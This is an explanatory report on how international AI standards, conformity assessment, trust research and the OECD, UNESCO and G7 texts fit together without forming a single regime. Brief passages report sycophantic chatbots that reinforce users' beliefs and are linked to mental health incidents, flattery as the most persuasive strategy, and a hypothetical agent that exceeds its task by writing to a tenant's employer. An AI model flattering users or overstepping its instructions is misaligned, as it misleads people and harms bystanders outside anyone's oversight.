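# International Standards for Trust and Risk Management in Advanced AI: Why There Is No Single Regime and What Exists Instead

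## What an international standard is and what a unified regime would need

International standards for artificial intelligence are published documents that set terms, requirements or test methods for AI systems and for the organisations that build and use them. Governments, companies and buyers use them to help decide when to trust a system and how to manage its risks. No single set of rules does this for the whole world. Instead, there are many partial instruments, including principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), technical standards, European law, national frameworks and the safety policies of individual companies. These differ in who writes them and how binding they are, but people often conflate them in public debate about "global AI standards".

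"Advanced AI" here means general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which companies build into many products, together with the agents and applications that run on them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a model that is frontier one year is ordinary two years later. The term excludes systems such as spam filters. But most instruments in this field cover all kinds of AI, and they apply to advanced systems only for that reason.

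### Five kinds of instrument

People use the word "standard" loosely for at least five kinds of document.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Governments, international organisations, companies | Nobody in law; those who endorse it make a political promise | Criticism |
| Technical standard | Experts and national bodies within a recognised standards organisation | Nobody, until a contract or a law calls for it | Loss of a certificate or a customer, where there was one |
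| Code of practice | A regulator, an industry, or both together | Those who sign up to it | Loss of signatory status, sometimes closer attention from a regulator |
| Regulation | A legislature, or an authority acting under one | Everyone within its scope in that jurisdiction | Fines, sales bans, removal of the product from the market |
| Treaty | States, by negotiation | The states that ratify it | A claim by another state, with whatever remedy the treaty provides |

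A requirement that developers test a system before release can take several forms. As a principle, it is one sentence that two governments can endorse while having quite different tests in mind. A technical standard would have to specify the test, the conditions and how to report the result. A code of practice might commit its signatories to run that test every six months. A regulation can make it illegal to sell the system without the test, and a treaty can oblige each state to pass such a regulation.

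### How ISO, IEC and ITU make standards

Three organisations in Geneva write many of the technical standards that governments accept as international. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most subjects, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical technology. The third, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), is a United Nations agency. ISO and the IEC share a committee for information technology, and its subcommittee on AI wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI.

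ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, and each has one vote. Under ISO's statutes, a published standard is a recommendation that members are free to follow or not.

The ISO/IEC (2026) rules for technical work set out how an idea becomes a standard. Someone, usually a national body, proposes a project. The countries active in the committee, called "P-members", then have 12 weeks to vote. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting approve and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, nominate experts. The experts write a working draft, speaking for themselves rather than for their governments or employers. National bodies then have 8 to 16 weeks to comment on a committee draft. The committee may revise and recirculate this draft several times, until the chair judges that there is consensus.

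Consensus here means general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity, and objectors have a right to be heard but no veto.

After that the national bodies vote twice, for 12 weeks on an "enquiry draft" and for six weeks on the final text. To pass each ballot, a draft needs two-thirds of the votes from P-members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against, including votes from countries that took no part in the drafting. Abstentions and "no" votes without technical comments do not count. Suppose 30 P-members vote, 21 in favour and nine against. The draft meets the first requirement with 70 per cent. If ten other countries vote and two of them vote against, 11 of the 40 votes, or 27.5 per cent, are against and the draft fails. A fairly small minority can therefore stop a text,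 which gives drafters a reason to leave out whatever a handful of countries cannot accept.

The default voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, not counting the time needed to write the text or settle the comments. To move faster, a committee can skip the committee draft, or publish a Technical Specification while the subject is still developing. For urgent needs, it can issue a Publicly Available Specification by simple majority, but this can reduce uniformity because competing specifications on the same subject may coexist. The first edition of a standard can remain unchanged for up to five years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed, although a committee may revise it sooner.

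ITU works differently because its members are states, with companies taking part alongside them. ITU's *Proceedings of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly* (2022) explain that an assembly meets every four years to choose the topics, and study groups write the standards, which are called Recommendations. More than 6,000 are in force. They are voluntary until a country writes them into its law, but compliance is high because, as ITU points out, following them lets networks connect to one another. A telephone company that ignores the relevant Recommendation may find that its calls do not go through. AI risk standards lack this incentive, since a developer that ignores them still has a product that works just as well. High compliance with telecommunications standards is therefore a poor guide to how widely companies would voluntarily follow safety standards.

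None of the three organisations has the power to inspect companies. ISO does not issue certificates for its standards or let anyone use its logo in connection with a certificate.

### One floor polisher, two countries

Checking whether something meets a standard is a separate field, called conformity assessment. ISO's *Conformity assessment* applies the term to any process that demonstrates whether a product, service, system or person meets the relevant requirements. For example, suppose a British firm makes a household floor polisher and wants to sell it in Australia as well as at home.

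The Australian and New Zealand safety standard for floor-treatment machines is an identical adoption of an IEC standard, according to UL Solutions' *Compliance Insights July 2025* (2025). The current edition was published in November 2022, with an application date three years later. It added a limit on how much the outer surfaces may heat up and changed the liquid and container position used in the spillage test. Manufacturers therefore have a numerical limit on surface heating and a procedure for measuring it.

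A laboratory tests the product and writes a report. The firm can also go to a certification body, an independent organisation that gives written assurance that the product meets specific requirements. An Australian retailer has no way of judging a laboratory in Leeds, so an accreditation body checks that the laboratory or certifier is competent for the particular kind of work. In Britain, this body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Accreditation is not compulsory, and a certifier without it may still be good, but the customer has to trust that it is.

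Accreditation bodies from other countries evaluate UKAS, and it helps evaluate them. They all use a common standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and there is no global inspector above them. UKAS sums up the aim as "Accredited once, accepted everywhere". Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) runs this arrangement. On 1 January 2026 it replaced two older bodies, one for laboratories and one for certifiers.

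Acceptance among accreditation bodies does not bind a regulator unless governments agree to it, as Britain and Australia have done. Under the *UK-Australia Mutual Recognition Agreement*, a government-appointed British laboratory can test the polisher against Australian regulations, and the firm can then sell it in Australia without further testing there. The British agreement continues the effects of an older treaty, Australia and the European Community's *Agreement on Mutual Recognition in Relation to Conformity Assessment, Certificates and Markings*, which expressly excludes any mutual acceptance of standards or technical regulations. Each side therefore accepts the other's testing but keeps its own rules. Either side may challenge the competence of a laboratory on the other's territory.

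Recognition of foreign certificates has limits even for household goods. EESS (2021), Australia's Electrical Equipment Safety System, sorts household electrical equipment into three levels of risk. Compliance Gate's *Electronic Product Standards and Regulations in Australia* lists floor polishers at Level 2, where EESS requires evidence of compliance and a file of documents but makes a certificate optional. A bread toaster is at Level 3 and needs a certificate of conformity from an Australian or New Zealand issuer, so a British certificate does not qualify. States are less willing to rely on another country's certificate when the risk is higher, which is a bad sign for recognition in AI.

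The electrical trade also has an IEC scheme for avoiding duplicate tests, in which national certification bodies accept each other's safety reports. IECEE's *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates* describes the ideal as "one product, one test, one mark, where applicable". The scheme works because everyone agrees what to measure. Testers can use a thermometer to check whether a casing is too hot, but they have no comparable way to determine whether a general-purpose model would give real help to someone building a weapon.

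### How a voluntary document gains force

A voluntary standard can become hard to avoid after it is published, most often through contracts. A bank that buys software may require the supplier to hold a certain certificate, and the supplier then faces a claim for breach of contract if it lets the certificate lapse. Public procurement works the same way on a larger scale, so a large government buyer can make a voluntary standard a condition of selling to it without passing a law. Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) supplies a model clause for regulations and procurement documents, under which only certificates from accredited bodies count.

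Courts can also give a standard legal weight, though more slowly. In a negligence claim, the judge has to decide what a careful firm would have done, and a widely used standard is convenient evidence of that. Whether a company followed the standard does not settle the case, but a company that departed from it will have to explain why.

Legislators can also use a standard in law. They can copy its text, cite it by number, or give a legal advantage to those who follow it, as the European Union does with its "presumption of conformity". A national standards body often republishes the international text as a national standard first, as happened with the floor polisher.

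The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), a treaty that binds every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), applies to these national choices. The WTO's *Technical barriers to trade* summarizes the agreement as one that "strongly encourages" members to base their measures on international standards, but the legal text is firmer. Where a member needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists, the member "shall use" the standard as a basis unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, for instance because of climate or basic technological problems. A regulation that has such an aim and follows the standard is also presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

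The rule can be enforced, as Peru showed in a dispute with the European Community over tinned fish. The Community allowed only one species to be sold as "sardines", while an international food standard allowed others under names such as "Pacific sardines". In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the Community should have based its regulation on that standard, even though the standard was voluntary.

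The TBT Agreement is likely to have less effect on advanced AI. It applies to products, so it covers a toy or a medical device with a model inside, but access to a model over the internet looks more like a service, which falls under a different WTO agreement. It also applies only once a country decides to regulate, so a government that sets no rules for AI does not breach it. The preamble, in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, recognises that countries may take measures to protect their essential security, and governments increasingly treat frontier models as a security matter. Finally, the document has to count as an international standard. A WTO committee has set six principles for judging this, which ISO/IEC list as transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and a development dimension. A company's own safety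 policy would not qualify, and a text from a small group of governments would have difficulty qualifying.

### The five conditions

The system for keeping floor polishers safe mostly works without a world authority. A manufacturer can find out what Australia requires, prove in its own country that the machine complies, and expect a regulator to act if the proof is false. To do the same for advanced AI, a unified regime would have to meet five conditions.

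A unified regime would need shared terms, so that "risk", "incident" or "general-purpose model" means the same thing in each country. Otherwise two governments can adopt the same wording and regulate different things.

A unified regime would need shared requirements, including limits. Many AI documents require an organisation to have a process for assessing risk, which is useful but doesn't establish what level of risk is too high. A manufacturer can be barred from selling a polisher that overheats, even if it keeps perfect records. The equivalent limit for AI is a level of capability or risk beyond which a developer must add specified safeguards or stop.

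A unified regime would also need shared ways of checking AI systems: test methods that give similar results when different testers use them, competent testers, and enough access to the system for meaningful tests. Countries would then need to recognize each other's findings. That recognition depends heavily on the shared checks, since a regulator has little reason to accept a foreign result without knowing how the tester reached it.

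The last condition is enforcement, which requires a body with the legal power to demand information, impose penalties and halt a release. That body need not be international. National authorities are enough for the polisher, because it reaches users only through a market they regulate and endangers only people near it. But people can misuse a model against a country where its developer has no office and sells nothing, and that country's regulator has no power over the developer or the training run. One of the main disputes between the rival plans for a global regime is whether this calls for an international inspectorate or only closer cooperation among national ones.

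Standards bodies can supply terms, requirements and test methods, and accreditation bodies can help get results accepted in other countries, but enforcement has to come from states. In December 2026, no AI regime met all five conditions.

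## Trust and trustworthiness: what the documents define and what they leave out

A unified regime would need shared terms, and "trustworthy AI" is probably the most common one across the documents in this field. It covers two ideas that people often confuse. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot fully check. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify relying on the system. People can trust a system that lacks those properties or distrust one that has them.

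Standards bodies have written a great deal about trustworthiness but rather little about trust. Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, is the better source on trust. Its researchers were concerned about autopilots long before chatbots existed.

### Calibrated trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) begins with accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the aircraft. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators can also trust automation too little. In some paper mills, they rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefit.

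Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. An operator can trust a system and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or doing so takes more effort than it saves. Surveys of trust and figures on usage therefore measure different things.

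Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is at the task in hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds this reliability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely a person's trust follows differences in capability, so someone who trusts a system that is right 60 per cent of the time about as much as one that is right 95 per cent of the time has low resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the machine as a whole. Specificity matters more for a general-purpose model than for an autopilot, since the same model may draft a good contract and then get a polling date wrong.

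More recent studies mostly count decisions to accept or reject advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) collects definitions in which over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. The same group of people can make both errors. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians assessing the output of an OpenAI reasoning model over-relied on it at a rate of 23.9 per cent and rejected correct output at a rate of 4.6 per cent. However, the researchers inferred trust from how physicians ranked the outputs and did not observe treatment.

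### How well people calibrate

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people learn from experience which systems to trust. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each then discussed five of them with an "advisor", OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's own view.

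Students whose adviser had always been right switched to its answer 95 per cent of the time, and those whose adviser had a mixed record switched 80 per cent of the time. Students whose adviser had been wrong four times out of four still switched 61 per cent of the time, even though they had also read a warning that it might be wrong. The 61 per cent overstates the adviser's influence, because the researchers had picked a question on which the student felt unsure, and they put the rate of switching by chance at about 40 per cent.

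Feedback helped people judge which models to follow. Across the experiments, people who learned the right answers followed helpful models 67 per cent of the time and unhelpful ones 21 per cent. Without feedback, they followed the always-wrong model 48 per cent of the time and the always-right one 38 per cent. Outside a laboratory, people mostly ask chatbots about things they do not know, and they may learn the right answer late or never. I think this is the best argument for having standards, because if users cannot judge for themselves how far to trust a model, somebody with better means of checking has to do part of the checking for them.

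Giving users more information has had mixed results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants who saw a single overall recommendation relied on it appropriately in 61.8 per cent of cases. Separate advice for each kind of data, with written explanations, raised this to 66.9 per cent. The gain came from people following the AI more often, and they became no better at telling good advice from bad. Someone who followed the AI every time would have scored 75 per cent, above the average in every condition. When a system is right most of the time, the usual measure of appropriate reliance can therefore give higher scores to people who follow it without thinking.

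*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises two earlier studies with similar findings. In one, explanations alone made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers, while people over-relied less on answers that cited sources. The other tested three interventions on 400 people: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was uncertain about, and advice that only implied its answer. All three reduced over-reliance in some settings but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

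A warning specific to each case may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, serious errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating derived from three other language models. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the effect could be quite small. Half the recommendations in the trial contained serious errors, far more than physicians should expect in practice. The method would also fail if all the models made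 the same mistake.

Surveys measure only the attitude of trust. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* covers a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. About 66 per cent used AI with some regularity, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth of respondents regularly used AI without being willing to trust it. People in emerging economies reported more trust than those in advanced ones, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. In a newer poll, Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 47 per cent of people across 32 countries trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, compared with 37 per cent in Britain.

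None of these figures is too high or too low in itself. A government could raise the 46 per cent figure by making AI systems more reliable or by running advertisements, and either would count as progress in the survey.

### One definition and three lists

The standards bodies have agreed to define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". An advisory group of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee for information technology, proposed this common definition after collecting existing material. It appears in ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), a technical report known as TR 24028, and in ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022). ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard for AI, has practically the same wording. India adopted TR 24028 unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness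 in Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

Because the definition of trustworthiness includes the word "verifiable", a system needs evidence to qualify, not just popularity. The phrase "stakeholders' expectations" is harder to apply. TR 24028 defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, is affected by it, or believes they are. For a bank's lending model, that includes at least the bank, the applicants and the regulator, who expect different things, and the definition contains no rule for choosing between them. Verification means confirming that a system fulfils specified requirements, so somebody has to specify them first. TR 24028 expressly excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope.

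Even where the documents agree on trustworthiness, they define related terms differently. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, an online table, lists the ISO/IEC definitions side by side. In TR 24028, accountability means that people can trace an action to whoever or whatever performed it, while in ISO/IEC 22989 it means being answerable to someone, which even a perfect activity log does not achieve. An autonomous system in TR 24028 follows rules it has learned by itself, while in ISO/IEC 22989 it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. A great many products meet the TR 24028 definition of autonomy, but few would meet the one in ISO/IEC 22989.

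Two other lists are at least as influential. The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, lists seven requirements. TR 24028 gives twelve characteristics as examples.

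| Subject | TR 24028 | NIST | EU expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working properly | Reliability, availability, quality | Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety |
| Safety | Safety | Safe | Technical robustness and safety |
| Security | Security, resilience, integrity, authenticity | Secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety |
| Privacy | Privacy | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance |
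| Openness and responsibility | Transparency, accountability | Accountable and transparent | Transparency; accountability |
| Explanation | Not listed | Explainable and interpretable | Part of transparency |
| Fairness | Not listed | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Human control | Not listed | Not listed | Human agency and oversight |
| Society and environment | Not listed | Not listed | Societal and environmental well-being |
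| Ease of use | Usability | Not listed | Accessibility, as part of fairness |

The three lists agree on the upper half of the table, which is roughly what engineers already expected of any important software. They differ on people and society. The gaps are smaller than they look, since the body of TR 24028 discusses explanation, bias and human control at some length, and NIST covers human oversight elsewhere in its framework. But a company that works from a list alone will miss what the rest of the document covers, and only the European list makes human oversight a requirement in its own right.

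The items on each list can conflict, and no list ranks them for those cases. For example, a lender that wants to check whether its model treats ethnic groups equally has to learn its applicants' ethnicity, which reduces their privacy. NIST describes validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, but otherwise tells organisations to weigh trade-offs in context. The European group gave its seven requirements equal importance and asked developers to record the trade-offs they make. It also said that development should not go ahead in a given form if that form allows no ethically acceptable trade-off.

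A general document could hardly do more, because a hospital needs a different balance from a lender. But this means two lenders can make opposite choices and both correctly say they followed the list, so an auditor would have no grounds for failing either.

### Four hard cases

Defining trustworthiness by "expectations" is flawed because a flattering chatbot can meet users' expectations without being accurate. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) links sycophantic behaviour, in which a system reinforces users' beliefs whether or not they are accurate, to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. The panel also notes that users often take confident language as evidence of reliability. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion.

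A chatbot that agrees with a user who wants agreement has met that user's expectations, and this can be verified from a transcript. Calling the chatbot untrustworthy means appealing to a different expectation, such as what the user would expect on reflection or what their family expects. NIST's "valid and reliable" helps only if the developer has stated that the chatbot is meant to give accurate answers. The European guidelines come closest to addressing the problem because under human agency they warn against manipulation, but they include no test for it.

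A system can be trustworthy without being trusted, as when people refuse to use a reliable tool. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites evidence that some users hesitate to accept predictions substantially more accurate than those of humans, even when the model provides explanations. TR 24028 calls this "disuse" and gives the example of a driver who overrides a correctly working automated system and causes an accident. But it sets no requirement, and the harm could occur even if the system had every characteristic on the three lists. Refusal is also not always an error, since someone may want a human to decide about their parole however accurate the machine is.

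Agents, which plan and use tools to pursue a goal, complicate the idea of trust because they can affect people who never chose to rely on them. For example, a landlord might tell an agent to chase late rent, and the agent might write to a tenant's employer. In Lee and See's account, trust matters only when one party depends on another to achieve their own goals, so the tenant has no trust to calibrate. The ISO/IEC definition does cover the tenant, as a stakeholder, but in practice nobody will ask what the tenant expects. TR 24028 defines trust as confidence that a system will behave "as intended", which here means as the landlord intended. The UN panel adds that there are no scientific guarantees that agents will follow instructions, and that cases in which they do not are accumulating. Bystanders such as the tenant can be protected only by requirements that someone else enforces.

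Voting advice in the 2026 US midterms is a more ordinary case. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 per cent of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude. Anthropic, which develops Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web. In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 21 per cent of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Those are different questions from where and when to vote, so multiplying the two figures would not give the number of voters misled.

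How much a voter should trust a source that is right 86 per cent of the time depends on the question. That accuracy would be excellent for film recommendations but is poor for a registration deadline, because the election office publishes the correct date and a voter who misses it cannot try again. The feedback that Jones and colleagues found people need arrives too late to be of use. Under all three lists, a wrong polling date would be a failure of reliability, but none contains a number, so they don't settle whether a 14 per cent error rate is acceptable.

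### Rules for the human side

The European Union has gone furthest in writing trust into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the possible tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on a system's output.

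Statutes rarely name a psychological error, as Article 14 does, but awareness may be a weak remedy. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those given access to ChatGPT answers containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given access to error-free answers. The trial shows that trained people remain vulnerable, but it had no untrained group, so it does not show that training is useless. Article 14 sets no level of human performance that oversight must reach, mentions over-reliance but not disuse, and covers only high-risk systems. These include systems intended to influence how people vote, but that category does not include an ordinary chatbot that gives a wrong polling date, because it has no such purpose.

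Two drafts would fill in some of the detail. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), issued for comment in Britain on 30 July 2026, is the draft European standard prEN 18229-3 on human oversight. According to its summary, CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* contains both requirements and guidance and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. This leaves overseers and their workload largely to their employers.

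The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). The draft reached the enquiry stage on 24 November 2025, and the German public could comment until 16 February 2026. It builds on an earlier specification for keeping automated AI systems controllable and is meant for organisations of every type. Because it is guidance, it contains no requirements for a certifier to check. Human oversight is also limited to situations where there is a decision to review, and a person using a chatbot alone has no overseer.

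Chinese experts are leading work on how people interact with AI systems. In July 2026 China registered several preliminary international projects, according to People's Daily Overseas Edition's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026), an article on whether Chinese-led AI standards are used abroad. The projects cover robot interfaces, eye-movement control, control by electrical signals from the muscles, and agents that visually impaired people can use. Several standards on affective computing, which detects and responds to human emotion, have reached the final draft stage. Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told the newspaper that these standards would make customer-service systems, humanoid robots and in-car assistants safer and more trustworthy.

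I doubt the second part follows. A system that reads a user's mood accurately may be more pleasant to use, and it may well be safer for a driver who is falling asleep. But its advice is no more likely to be correct, and the same ability would help a chatbot flatter its users. The EU is warier and bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Fan's account sets no limit on how a product may use the moods it detects.

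## Shared principles: the OECD Recommendation and the texts built on it

OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a short document and the closest thing governments have to a common text on trustworthy AI. It contains five principles for anyone who builds or runs AI systems and five recommendations to governments. A group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions and civil society worked out the principles in four meetings, and OECD ministers adopted the text on 22 May 2019. OECD calls it the first intergovernmental standard on AI, but it is a standard only in a loose sense, because it contains nothing a laboratory could test.

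The OECD can bind its members by adopting a Decision. A Recommendation, like other statements of principle, is only a political commitment, but other governments expect adherents to do their best to carry it out.

In 2019, 42 countries signed the Recommendation, including the United States but not China, according to Agence Europe. White & Case's *AI Watch* counted 46 governments by July 2021. The OECD's overview now lists 47, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) breaks down into 38 OECD members and nine partners. The true figure may be 48, since Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) describes Saudi Arabia as one of ten non-members that adhere. According to OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a country must adhere to the Recommendation before it can join the Global Partnership on AI, a group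 of 46 countries and the EU that cooperates on AI policy.

| Principle | What it covers | What changed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Benefits for people and the planet, less inequality | Express mention of environmental sustainability |
| Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Non-discrimination, freedom, labour rights, human oversight | New title; misinformation and disinformation; misuse and unintended uses |
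| Transparency and explainability | Telling people when they are dealing with AI, and letting them understand and challenge its output | More detail on what to disclose, such as a system's capabilities and limitations |
| Robustness, security and safety | Working properly and without unreasonable risk, including under foreseeable misuse | Ways to override, repair or retire a system safely; integrity of information |
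| Accountability | Responsibility for the other principles, with records and risk management | Traceability and risk management, previously under robustness; cooperation with suppliers and users |

Under the Recommendation, governments should invest in research, build up data and computing infrastructure, make rules that work with those of other countries, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally. That cooperation includes promoting global technical standards and developing indicators for comparing countries. OECD (2026) now publishes an index of national AI capabilities and of progress in implementing the Recommendation. The index measures governments, so a high score does not show that companies in that country follow the principles.

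Under three of the five principles, organisations should act in ways that suit the context and are "consistent with the state of the art". This wording lets one text cover a film recommender and a surgical robot, but it also lets each organisation decide how much is enough. For frontier models, the state of the art is largely whatever the leading developers already do, so it is hard to use these clauses to demand more of those developers.

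### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The OECD changed its definition of an AI system first, on 8 November 2023. The 2019 version covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives defined by humans. This definition did not fit chatbots well, because they mostly write text and many of their aims come from training data and were never written down. Under the current definition, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs, which can include "content", and its objectives may be explicit or implicit. The OECD also replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones and recognised that some systems keep changing after deployment.

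The revision of 3 May 2024 changed the principles themselves. Digital Policy Alert counts three entirely new provisions; the other changes amended or moved existing text. The second principle was previously titled "Human centered values and fairness", according to *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation*. The provision most directly relevant to advanced AI is probably the one on overriding, repairing or decommissioning systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. But it applies only "as appropriate", and the text does not specify how quickly a shutdown has to work or who may order one.

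The revision also changed the AI life cycle. In its implementation report, OECD (2024) proposed replacing a two-level scheme, in which one broad phase contained several activities, with a single list. The list in the revised Recommendation runs from planning and design through data, model building, testing, deployment and operation to retirement. Model building now expressly includes adapting an existing model, so the life cycle covers a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model for use in hospitals.

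### How the definition spread

In June 2019, a month after OECD ministers adopted the Recommendation, G20 leaders welcomed the G20 AI Principles at their Osaka summit. The G20 had drawn these from the OECD text, so China and Russia endorsed much the same principles without adhering to the Recommendation. However, they endorsed the 2019 wording, and the OECD's later revisions do not change the G20 text.

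The OECD says that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use its definition and life cycle in laws, regulations or guidance. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a human rights treaty, matches most closely, reproducing the revised definition almost word for word. The treaty also uses the AI system life cycle to set its scope, covering activities within it that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

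The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act defined AI partly through a list of techniques, such as machine learning and statistical methods. The final Act dropped the list and adopted a definition very close to the OECD's revised one. Negotiators reached political agreement in December 2023, a month after the OECD updated its text. The OECD also borrowed from the EU, since the Commission's proposal counted "content" as an output two years before the OECD did.

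Congress wrote the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system, which refers to human-defined objectives, into the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the OECD's later revision did not change the statute. Countries can also interpret the same definition differently. A recital of the EU AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so a country that copied the definition without this recital might regulate more software than the EU does.

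### UNESCO's wider text

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. UNESCO then had 193 member states, about four times the number of governments that adhere to the OECD text. They included China but not the United States, which rejoined in 2023 and gave notice in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. Neither text therefore has the lasting support of both leading AI powers.

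The UNESCO text is much longer and goes further on rights and culture. It has four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, including gender, culture, education, health and the environment. Under it, governments should consider, for example, how AI affects endangered languages. Unlike the OECD principles, the text also rejects some uses outright: states should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. China joined the consensus on the text but still runs one of the world's largest surveillance camera networks.

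UNESCO avoided a fixed definition of AI, reasoning that any definition would have to change with the technology. It loosely describes AI systems as ones that process data in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour. That may be sensible in an ethical text, but the OECD definition is more useful to a legislator who needs to decide which products a law covers.

UNESCO offers a readiness assessment instead of enforcement. The assessment is a long questionnaire about a country's laws, society, education, economy and infrastructure. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, by the research group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), treats the assessment's use by many countries as a sign of progress. The assessment can show a ministry where it lacks staff or laws, but it does not examine particular AI systems, and a country that does badly loses at most some prestige.

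### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The OECD and UNESCO texts are mainly for governments, while the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, wrote a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in May 2023. By December, the G7 had adopted the code and a set of guiding principles for everyone involved in AI. Developers who follow the code take 11 actions. They assess and reduce risks before and after release, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, secure their models, and help users recognise AI-generated content. The remaining actions cover internal governance, safety research, work on global problems, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property. *The Gender Code* (2025) observes that neither the principles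 nor the code mentions gender, although UNESCO's text has a chapter on it.

The code is voluntary, and at first outsiders could not tell whether a company was following it. The G7 therefore asked the OECD to develop a way of monitoring it, and the OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025. The original framework had 39 questions in seven sections that roughly followed the code (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). Companies explained how they identify and test for risks, who is responsible for managing them, what they publish, how they handle incidents and whether they label AI output. Only organisations in OECD countries, member countries of the Global Partnership on AI or other countries that adhere to the Recommendation could take part, which excluded Chinese developers.

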